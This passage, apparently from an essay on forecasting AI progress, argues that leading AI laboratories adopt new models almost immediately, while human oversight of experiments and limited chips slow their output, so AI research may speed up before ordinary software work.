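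For a leading laboratory, a forecaster can reasonably set the lead time near zero and ignore the years that ordinary firms take to go from 10% to 90% adoption. The forecaster should still expect output to grow less than task speed, because laboratories need people to choose experiments and check results, and chips to run the experiments. A base rate for these laboratories would be nearly meaningless because there are so few of them that one company's decision to pause or to trust its agents could change the rate for the whole group. Most other firms would get the improved models later and adopt them at their own pace, so AI research could speed up well before ordinary software work does.
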